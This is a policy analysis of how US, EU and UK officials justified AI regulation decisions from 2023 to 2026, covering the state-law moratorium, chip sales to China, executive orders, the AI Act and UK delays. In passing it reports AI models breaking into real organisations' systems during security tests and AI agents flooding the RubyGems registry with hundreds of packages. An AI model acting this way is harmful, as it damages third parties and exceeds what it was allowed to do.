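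The opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from every state. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. A writers' union and parents whose children had died after harm online also appealed to senators.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had the most influence on the outcome. She said the states had protected children and entertainers while Congress had failed to act. Cruz offered to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including those protecting children and musicians. Blackburn agreed, then withdrew because of "problems with the language". Critics had pointed out that the compromise could still block a state from enforcing an exempted law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee,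 called the deal a "giveaway to tech companies" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). She and Blackburn then proposed removing the moratorium.

Cruz's concessions are good evidence of what he thought the opposition cared about. He offered exemptions for children's safety and performers, and none of the reported exemptions concerned the dangers of the most capable models. Sen. Marsha Blackburn warned in her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that technology companies could exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not oppose preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy first.

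The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates how many senators rejected the arguments about China and growth. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters gained nothing by voting for the moratorium. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. Democrats held 47 of the 100 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to remove it. The vote does show that the arguments, with heavy lobbying behind them, could not keep the support of almost every Republican, which the moratorium needed to survive.

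### A $600 billion growth argument

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time with the annual defence bill. To help them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) on 28 November. The CCIA estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, with $39 billion coming from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from higher tax revenue.

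CCIA based its estimate of the tax revenue on a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The forecast, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), projected that AI would make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. CCIA applied that percentage to a forecast output of $43.9 trillion, which gives $659 billion of extra output in that year. It assumed that the government would collect 17.3% of this, or $114 billion, in tax. It repeated the calculation for each earlier year, with smaller gains, and added up the results.

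The main flaw is that CCIA credited preemption with the whole difference Arnon found between an economy that uses AI and one that has none. This assumes that state laws would otherwise prevent all of AI's economic benefits until after 2035, but CCIA itself claims only that state laws would delay "most" of them. If state laws blocked a smaller share of the gain, CCIA's method would produce a much smaller figure.

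| Share of AI's economic gain that state laws would block | Extra federal tax revenue from preemption, 2026–2035 ($bn) |
|---|---|
| 100% (CCIA's calculation) | 561 |
| 50% | 281 |
| 25% | 140 |
| 10% | 56 |

Arnon also made a "very preliminary" estimate that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. CCIA therefore expects 50% more from preemption alone than Arnon expects from AI as a whole. The estimates differ partly because CCIA spread the gain evenly over the decade, while Arnon expected little of it in the first few years. AI has advanced quickly since Arnon wrote, so the total gain may be larger, but that would not show how much of it depends on preemption.

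The $39 billion figure also depends on CCIA's assumption, made without evidence, that uniform rules would increase the use of AI by 20% among the government's professional contractors. CCIA multiplied the 20% by a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, then applied the resulting 3% to $1.3 trillion of contracts.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total benefit at up to $269 billion. That lower estimate assumed that AI would add more to growth, about 0.4 percentage points a year compared with roughly 0.15 in November. But in May CCIA counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year, while in November it let the gains accumulate. The estimate more than doubled because CCIA changed its method, not because it had new evidence about state laws.

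Conflicting state laws can still cost companies money. A better estimate would compare how quickly businesses adopt AI in states with and without such laws, and would subtract any harm the laws prevent, which CCIA left out. The association published its first figure five weeks before the 99–1 vote and its second while Congress was considering the defence bill. Congress did not pass preemption either time, so supporting the growth argument with a large figure was not enough to get it passed.

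### From an executive order to a federal floor

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which did not need the Senate's approval and was published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He also objected to 50 different sets of rules, to state laws that he said would embed ideological bias in AI models, and to states regulating beyond their borders.

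Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to withhold some broadband funds from states whose AI laws they judged "onerous", much as Cruz had tried to do. And he asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones.

Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres or state governments' own use of AI. The exemption for child safety addresses one of the main objections to the moratorium, which suggests that the White House had learned from the defeat. Trump did not exempt state laws such as California's SB 53 on the safety of the most capable models.

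In January 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, urged Congress to pass temporary preemption, citing innovation, consumer protection, competition and national security (*AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026). The White House sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) summarises their aims as encouraging innovation, promoting American dominance in AI and preempting certain state laws.

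In Congress, supporters of preemption had to offer more, such as the compulsory audits in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. Trahan, a Democrat, had already faced significant criticism over the draft's three-year limit on state laws (Roll Call, 2026). Trahan defended the draft by saying that AI's threats to security, safety and jobs were "here and growing by the day" (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Obernolte also mentioned emerging risks, along with innovation and American leadership.

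On 23 July they introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their duties, which vary with the developer's size, include independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing catastrophic risks. The act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about risk. By 17 September House committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

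On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. The full text had not appeared when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the change ten days later. The Democrats' House victory on 3 November explains the revision better than any new argument about AI does, because Trahan's party would soon control which bills reached a vote. China was no less of a rival than in July, and companies still wanted uniform rules.

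Companies had also become less united. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill that resembled the laws in California and New York. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that if several large states passed similar laws, they would in effect create a national standard, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). A developer that can accept such a standard has less reason to lobby for preemption.

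### Chips for China

The competition argument and Nvidia's commercial interest supported opposite decisions on selling advanced chips to China. In December 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the Trump administration allowed sales of the H200 chip to approved customers there. Trump signed his order about winning the AI race the same month.

Lobbying explains the approval better than a wish to stay ahead does, though both are possible. An official who wants to beat China might sell it chips so that Chinese companies depend on American technology, as OpenAI had argued about other countries, but would still want to keep the chips from the Chinese military. A New York Times investigation, which Lau and colleagues cite, found that the two dozen or so companies the Commerce Department had approved included some with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

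By 11 May 2026 the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals are evidence of what officials would allow, but by May they had given Chinese developers no extra computing power.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips. Companies now need a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This closes a way for Chinese developers to use the chips remotely without importing them.

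The competition argument was as strong in December 2025 as in November 2026, so it can't explain the change by itself. In late October, newspapers reported that American intelligence officials suspected a person close to Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. The New York Times published its investigation of the approved buyers on 7 November, four days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. These events made it politically risky to look lenient towards Nvidia, but the company kept its access to the president. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Trump pressed the board to reinstate him, which it did 11 days later.

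A similar conflict may follow over Chinese AI models that anyone can download. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reports that in August the White House was considering a ban on them despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies. A ban would fit the competition argument, but it would also protect American developers from cheaper rivals, so it would not clearly show which explanation is right.

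### Twelve days and sixty fewer days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find weaknesses in much of the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks. In May, 32 House members from both parties asked the White House to act on the large number of newly discovered software flaws. Disagreement among officials and Trump's summit in China delayed the response.

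Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May with executives from several AI companies in the room, but cancelled the event. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that Trump said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a nearly identical order, number 14409, on 2 June.

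Both the draft order and the one Trump signed were voluntary, and both ruled out any requirement for a licence. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive difference was how early the government could have access to a model. The draft allowed access up to 90 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the signed order reduced this to 30 days. Trusted partners may get the model well before the public can use it.

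Cutting the period from 90 days to 30 would do little to protect America's lead, because developers can work on their next model while officials test the current one. In May a Commerce Department analysis put a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the best American ones. Ninety days is more than a third of that gap and 30 days is about an eighth, but a later release does not shorten the technical lead by the same amount. Any developer who found 90 days too long could also have offered fewer, or none.

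Lobbying may also explain the delay. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had by then left the White House. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". But OpenAI called the signed order an important step, so not everyone in the industry shared his view. The competition argument was also a reason to postpone the order, so the postponement can't show whether that argument or the lobbying moved Trump.

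The best explanation for Trump's decision to sign the order is evidence that AI could now threaten banks and government computers. If he had thought that any early government access would endanger the lead, a shorter period would not have satisfied him. The competition argument, the lobbying or both may have shortened that access by 60 days, but they did not stop the order.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". But Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials might use their early access to extract concessions from developers, which would make the system less voluntary than it looks.

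### After DeepSeek and the break-ins

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the week Trump returned to office. Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI policies within hours of his inauguration, so R1's success did not cause that decision. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by Sen. Jim Banks's office, attributes the administration's growing emphasis on China to advances by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies.

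DeepSeek's R1 model had a clearer effect on what people said than on what they decided. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited R1 when they wrote to the White House, but Trump named neither the model nor the company in his executive orders of December 2025 and June 2026. If R1 had made the competition argument decisive in Congress, the moratorium probably would have survived the vote five months later. If it had made officials determined to hold China back, they probably would not have approved the H200 sales.

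In July 2026 several AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month, but they had already proposed audits in June, so the bill did not originate with the incidents. In August the administration circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models. The plan soon stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

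By September the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were asking for a coordinated slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Congress was divided and did not act.

This is the closest Washington has come to deciding on a pause, and the competition argument won out over the stated wishes of the leading developers. But competition may not have been decisive, because Trump also said the danger was exaggerated, and someone who believes that has no reason to slow down even without a rival. To know which reason mattered, we would need to know what he would have done if he had believed the warnings.

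Officials have also drawn opposite conclusions from America's lead about whether to work with China. In May, Bessent said the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. He instead announced that the leaders of six American technology companies had signed a voluntary accord to address concerns about AI.

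The July break-ins are not the stated reason for any known federal measure. They may have encouraged the draft order or the accord, but the administration had started moving towards voluntary arrangements in the spring, after Mythos.

### Which officials cited a technical solution

No official appears to have defended any of these decisions by saying that researchers would soon solve alignment. The evidence for this is strongest for the two executive orders, in which Trump explained his reasons at some length. It is weaker for the moratorium, since a senator could have made the argument in a speech that reporters ignored. For the chip sales, the promise of a fix would have been largely irrelevant.

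Officials did express faith in another technical solution, stronger cyber defence. In the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump promised to deploy "the best and most secure technology" quickly against threats to the country. He directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence. He also created a clearinghouse through which government and companies would work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued later that month that even a six-day lead over China would matter, because Americans could use it to find and fix weaknesses before an enemy exploited them.

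These measures protect computers from people who use AI to attack them, but they do nothing to make an AI system pursue its developers' intentions. Attackers can also exploit a flaw before anyone has installed the repair. The 32 House members who wrote to the White House raised this problem, warning that repairs "may struggle to keep pace" with discoveries of flaws.

Officials asked for more government involvement because they had faith in defensive technology. Agencies need early access to a model to fix the flaws it finds. That faith may also have made a voluntary system seem sufficient, but the White House cited free speech and innovation as its reasons for not overseeing all new models.

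The argument that the science is immature was no more prominent. Trump told the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to decide which results should trigger special treatment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had gone further in the autumn of 2025, with a bill requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before release (Fortune, 2026). Both treated better testing as work the government could start immediately.

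## The EU: from the AI Act to its delay

Unlike Congress, the European Union has passed a general law on AI. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties it imposes take effect in stages. EU regulations open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators state their reasons, so the public record of those reasons is unusually full.

### Codes of conduct or law

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. It put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but had no chapter on models like those behind ChatGPT, which have no single use. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to regulate the developers of such models too. That October Spain, which was chairing the Council, looked for a compromise. According to Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association, Spain proposed transparency duties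 for all these models and further duties for "very capable" ones, which regulators would identify by the computing power used to train them. A third set of duties would cover the most widely used systems.

Google (2023) wanted regulators to identify the most capable models by testing what they could do rather than by computing power. It also wanted voluntary codes to settle how developers should assess risks, which tests to use and what protections to adopt. This is a mild form of the immature-science argument, in which the law sets the goal and experts work out the tests later.

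In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy went further and opposed writing "untested norms" into law, preferring "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the time being, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they said Europe needed rules that foster "innovation and competition" to be at the forefront of AI. They also argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*.

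The objection to untested norms resembles the immature-science argument, though it concerns legal rules more than safety tests. The claim about applications goes further, because if the technology carries no risk of its own, researchers have nothing to fix and a promise to solve alignment would be irrelevant. That view is hard to reconcile with the break-ins of July 2026, when models attacked real organisations during tests.

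The competition argument also differed in Europe. American officials feared losing a lead, while Europeans wanted to catch up with both the United States and China, so their version is harder to separate from the growth argument. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, complained in its *Joint statement* (2023) that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a target of 75% by 2030, and that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (private start-ups worth over $1 billion) came from the EU. These figures show that Europe was behind, but the AI Act cannot have caused the gap because it was not yet law.

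### The campaign by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, pressed their governments to oppose rules for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that Mistral put Cédric O, a former French digital minister with access to President Emmanuel Macron, in charge of its EU relations. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 companies said the act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness.

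Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later concluded that the two start-ups' lobbying had made the difference. O's access and the timing make this plausible. But a French president who wants a national AI champion may oppose such rules without being lobbied, and the published documents don't show what Macron thought before O spoke to him. In late February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which Jacobin (2024) says undercut its image as a European challenger to Silicon Valley. Negotiators had agreed on the act in December, so the news came too late to change the deal.

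The table compares what each side wanted with the final act.

| Proposal | Supporter | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties for developers of general-purpose models | Parliament | Included, with the strictest duties only for the most capable models |
| Codes of conduct instead of legal duties | France, Germany and Italy | Rejected, but developers can use a code to show that they comply |
| Tests of capability, not computing power, to select the most capable models | Google | Mostly rejected: the act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualify |
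| Voluntary codes to settle the details of risk assessment | Google | Largely accepted |

France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population and could have blocked the act in the Council with the support of any fourth country. Even with that bargaining power, their argument that Europe needed to catch up in AI only weakened the rules, and they accepted binding duties.

In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory and two other watchdogs said that lobbying had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted". The complaint is fair for ordinary models, whose developers mainly have to provide documentation. But it understates the duties of developers of the most capable models, who must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

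The reporting duty has already had some effect. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, about the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI didn't report that its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages in May 2026. Legislators had defined a "serious incident" with particular AI systems in mind and didn't adapt the definition when they added the rules on models, so it may exclude cyberattacks that cause no physical damage. Hasty drafting explains this gap at least as well as lobbying does.

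### Technical claims in the record

Companies also told the EU that particular techniques made some rules unworkable or unnecessary. In a 2021 submission that Yew and Judge describe, Google asked the Commission to prioritize techniques that protect privacy, such as federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on people's devices. Google argued that because developers never handle this data, they could not easily show that it met the act's quality requirements or give regulators direct access to it.

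The conflict is real, but the final act does not include the exemption sought in the submission. It has no explicit exception for privacy techniques, and regulators can still obtain the training data of high-risk systems when they need it. The 2026 amendments treat such techniques as an extra duty. A company that wants to use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, then protect the real data with "state-of-the-art" privacy measures.

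Google had more success with open-source software, meaning programs that anyone can inspect, change and share. The final act exempts open-source systems, as Google had asked, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to certain transparency duties. Many others also supported open software. Google argued that such software is important for innovation, which is an argument about growth rather than a promise about safety.

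*How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, reports that in October 2024 the Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude to answer the public's questions about its historical archive. The claim mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's Constitutional AI "ensures" good behaviour, came from the Parliament's archive unit. The unit also wrote in its documents that Claude's training would prevent it from processing personal data improperly.

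According to ICCL, the unit relied on these assurances and did not assess the risks or the effects on data protection. It tested the system with 30 questions in French, and Claude got the first president of the European Commission wrong. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* stresses that the tool opened 2.1 million documents to the public and cut the time to search and analyse them by 80%, which does not contradict ICCL's account.

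This is a clear example of officials accepting a developer's technical promise in place of a legal check. But they were buying a chatbot after the AI Act had become law, so the promise can't have influenced the act. The promise was also about how an existing product behaves, not about a future solution to alignment.

### The Code of Practice

The act briefly describes the duties for general-purpose models and leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who had asked the US Senate for licensing in 2023. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act, and the Commission has promised them "increased trust".

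The second draft, from December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers had to assess. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they might consider, which was one of the most disputed changes between drafts. The final code names four risks that developers of the most capable models must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The drafters kept loss of control, which would have been the natural risk to drop if they had expected researchers to solve alignment soon.

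Companies had criticized the second draft. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called it "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the drafters to stay within the scope of the act and make the measures "less prescriptive". It based this request on the purpose of the act and the needs of Europe's growing AI industry, whereas Anthropic, using similar words in California, had cited the immaturity of safety science.

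Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that two campaign groups had found that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting. That could explain why some measures became weaker, but the companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that it objected mainly to the chapters on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. The American government had also objected to the draft in April 2025, but the Commission published the code anyway.

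The state of safety science probably did affect the form of the safety chapter. The chapter asks developers to use the best available tests and to justify the level of risk they consider acceptable, but it doesn't set that level. California's SB 53 leaves developers a similar choice. Such a rule could reflect scientists' uncertainty about where to set a limit, but it could also reflect negotiators' desire to get companies to sign.

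### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone and simplify parts of the AI Act, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to begin.

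The table compares the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) with the resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Once the Commission confirms that standards or other aids are ready, with a latest date | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
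| Staff training in AI | Governments encourage it, and the general duty on companies ends | Companies must still support it, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge |
| Public registration of systems that companies judge exempt from the high-risk rules | Abolished | Kept, with less information |
| Time for existing AI generators to start marking their output | Six months | Four months |
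| Machinery | No special treatment | Moved to machinery law, which must gain equivalent AI requirements by August 2028 |
| AI that makes sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without consent | No new ban | Banned |

The high-risk rules for listed uses will start 16 months late and those for products 12 months late. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new start date can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design.

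### Why the Commission proposed a delay

The Commission's main argument for the delay was that companies would face higher costs if the duties began before the standards and enforcement authorities were ready. Companies can show that they comply with the act by following harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules.

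Missing standards explain at most part of the package. The Commission presented the bill as part of a wider programme to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive, and it was already amending other laws to that end. It estimated that the AI changes could save €297 million to €433 million. Even the higher figure is less than €1 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, so the direct savings would do little for growth.

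Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, strongly influenced the wider programme. In a September 2024 report for the Commission, he warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in new technology. He blamed several causes, including low investment and overlapping rules, and named the AI Act among the laws that burden companies. The Commission does not mention the report in its explanation of the Omnibus, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, sees Draghi's influence in the language of "simplification" and "competitiveness" surrounding the Omnibus.

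In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and a Commission spokesman ruled it out. The standards bodies then missed their second deadline. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed one. The companies' public appeal was therefore not enough by itself. Both the missed deadline and Draghi's call came before the Commission changed its position, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

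The United States also applied pressure. In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. This pressure may have made the Commission keener to simplify its laws. But the Omnibus gave little relief to American developers of the most capable models, whose duties had already begun in August 2025. Some companies wanted the EU to pause those duties too, but it refused. Five days after the Commission announced the Omnibus, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked in Brussels for further changes to digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs.

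### Standards and solutions

The Commission wanted to wait for standards that tell companies how to meet their duties, so that the duties could begin once the standards were ready. This is different from waiting for researchers to solve alignment, which would make the duties unnecessary. The Commission did not predict in its explanation that AI would soon be safe without rules, and neither did the European Parliament and Council in the recitals of the final law. They listed "unpredictable model behaviour" and poor robustness there among the dangers that the high-risk rules address.

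Immature science may still have caused some of the delay. The first standard to appear covers how a company should organise its quality checks, which a committee can describe without new research. To write a standard for robustness, a committee has to agree on how to measure it. But the legislators did not cite immature science, and committees can be slow for many other reasons.

Where the legislators did discuss safety techniques, they required companies to use them. The new ban on abusive images covers a system that can foreseeably produce them unless its developer has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. These safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so a developer can't avoid the ban by promising a better filter later.

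### Capture or late paperwork?

Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, accuses large technology companies of "epistemic capture", or control of the knowledge that regulators depend on. These companies employ many of the researchers who understand the most advanced models, and universities cannot match their resources. Ruschemeier also objects that private standards bodies delayed a democratic law by failing to do their work, which gave the AI industry extra time without obligations. But Ruschemeier accepts that geopolitical tension, economic trends and new political majorities also contributed.

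The Commission replies that the changes are technical and do not lower protection. It received 513 responses to its main call for evidence and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized companies. It says the feedback "converged" on simpler application of some digital rules. It did not prepare a full impact assessment because, it says, there were no policy options to compare.

Parts of this defence are weak. People who apply for a job in early 2027 will have less protection than the original act promised, and systems launched before the new date may escape the rules for years. Lawmakers also had options to compare, since Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates to give companies certainty. With fixed dates, the rules will not start early even if all the standards are ready in 2026.

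The charge that industry captured the process is also hard to prove. The standards were missing, and governments and the Commission, whose guidance was late, share the blame with the private bodies. Parliament and the Council also restored some duties that the Commission had wanted to remove. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", which would be odd if industry had controlled the process.

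Missing standards were a reason for delay only where companies had no substitute for them. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, but developers' duties applied and the Commission had been able to impose fines since August. It could point developers to the Code of Practice instead. However, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make that code binding on every developer. The legislators' stated reason was that codes have limited legal effect and don't need this kind of formal approval.

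Another postponement would be a better test of the Commission's explanation. If companies win one even though the remaining standards are ready by late 2027, missing standards will not explain the delay.

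## The UK: safety science first, legislation postponed

Britain's official position was that AI safety science was too immature to legislate on, and prime ministers from both main parties made that argument themselves. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising a law on the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced one, and its business secretary was arguing against such a law.

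### Sunak's case for waiting

In March 2023 the Conservative government proposed in a white paper that existing regulators apply five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, without a new AI law. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, defended this approach on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", as a point of principle, because his government believed in encouraging innovation. He also asked how ministers could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

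Taken literally, "in any case" implies that the scientific argument was secondary, and that a government that put innovation first would have waited anyway. But the order of two sentences in a speech is weak evidence of what decided the policy, and Sunak did spend money to gain the missing knowledge. In the same speech he announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public funding. Sunak said companies should not mark their own homework, but he gave the institute no legal power to see their models. Developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that several had yet to give the institute that access.

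In its February 2024 response to comments on the white paper, the government said that every country would eventually have to legislate "once understanding of risk has matured". It argued that binding measures introduced too soon might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation.

This is the immature-science argument, not a promised technical fix. Sunak's government expected research to make a good law possible. It also predicted laws everywhere, which it would have had no reason to do if it thought researchers would soon solve alignment. Sunak may also have thought that waiting carried little risk, since he described losing control of AI as an extreme and unlikely case and told people not to lose sleep over it. The institute has since begun to fund alignment research through a £15 million programme launched in 2025, but no minister appears to have cited that research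 as a reason to do without a law.

### Labour's changing reasons

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, mentioned such legislation but did not name a bill. In November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would follow within a year. The bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an independent body.

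The table lists what happened next. The reasons in its last column come from The Guardian, in some cases as cited by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, and from Breese (2026) in the openDemocracy article *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

| Date | Decision | Reasons ministers gave | Reasons journalists reported |
|---|---|---|---|
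| January 2025 | Prime Minister Keir Starmer adopts the AI Opportunities Action Plan | Growth; a need to test AI before regulating it | None found |
| February 2025 | The bill, once expected before Christmas 2024, slips to the summer | More work on the proposals before a consultation | Alignment with Washington; fear of putting off AI companies |
| June 2025 | The bill slips by at least another year | A broader bill could cover copyright as well as safety | It would not be ready for the next King's Speech |
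| October 2026 | AI minister Kanishka Narayan sees no need for a bill | Copyright law and a lack of data centres already prevent superintelligence in Britain | Disagreement over how far rules should go and which risks to cover |
| December 2026 | Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejects a law | Britain might lose access to the best models; no country can do it alone | Officials fear that the institute would lose early access |

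Growth was the most consistent reason for postponing legislation. The Action Plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, advised ministers to keep Britain's regulation light as an advantage over stricter countries. When Starmer launched the plan, he also said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". Labour had by then adopted both of Sunak's reasons for waiting, growth and the need to understand AI first.

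The evidence for alignment with Washington comes mostly from February 2025. On 11 February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Three days later the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security rather than subjects such as bias. The government denied that it was following the Americans. It said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security, which is a complaint that the text was too weak on the gravest dangers. The institute's new name is consistent with either explanation.

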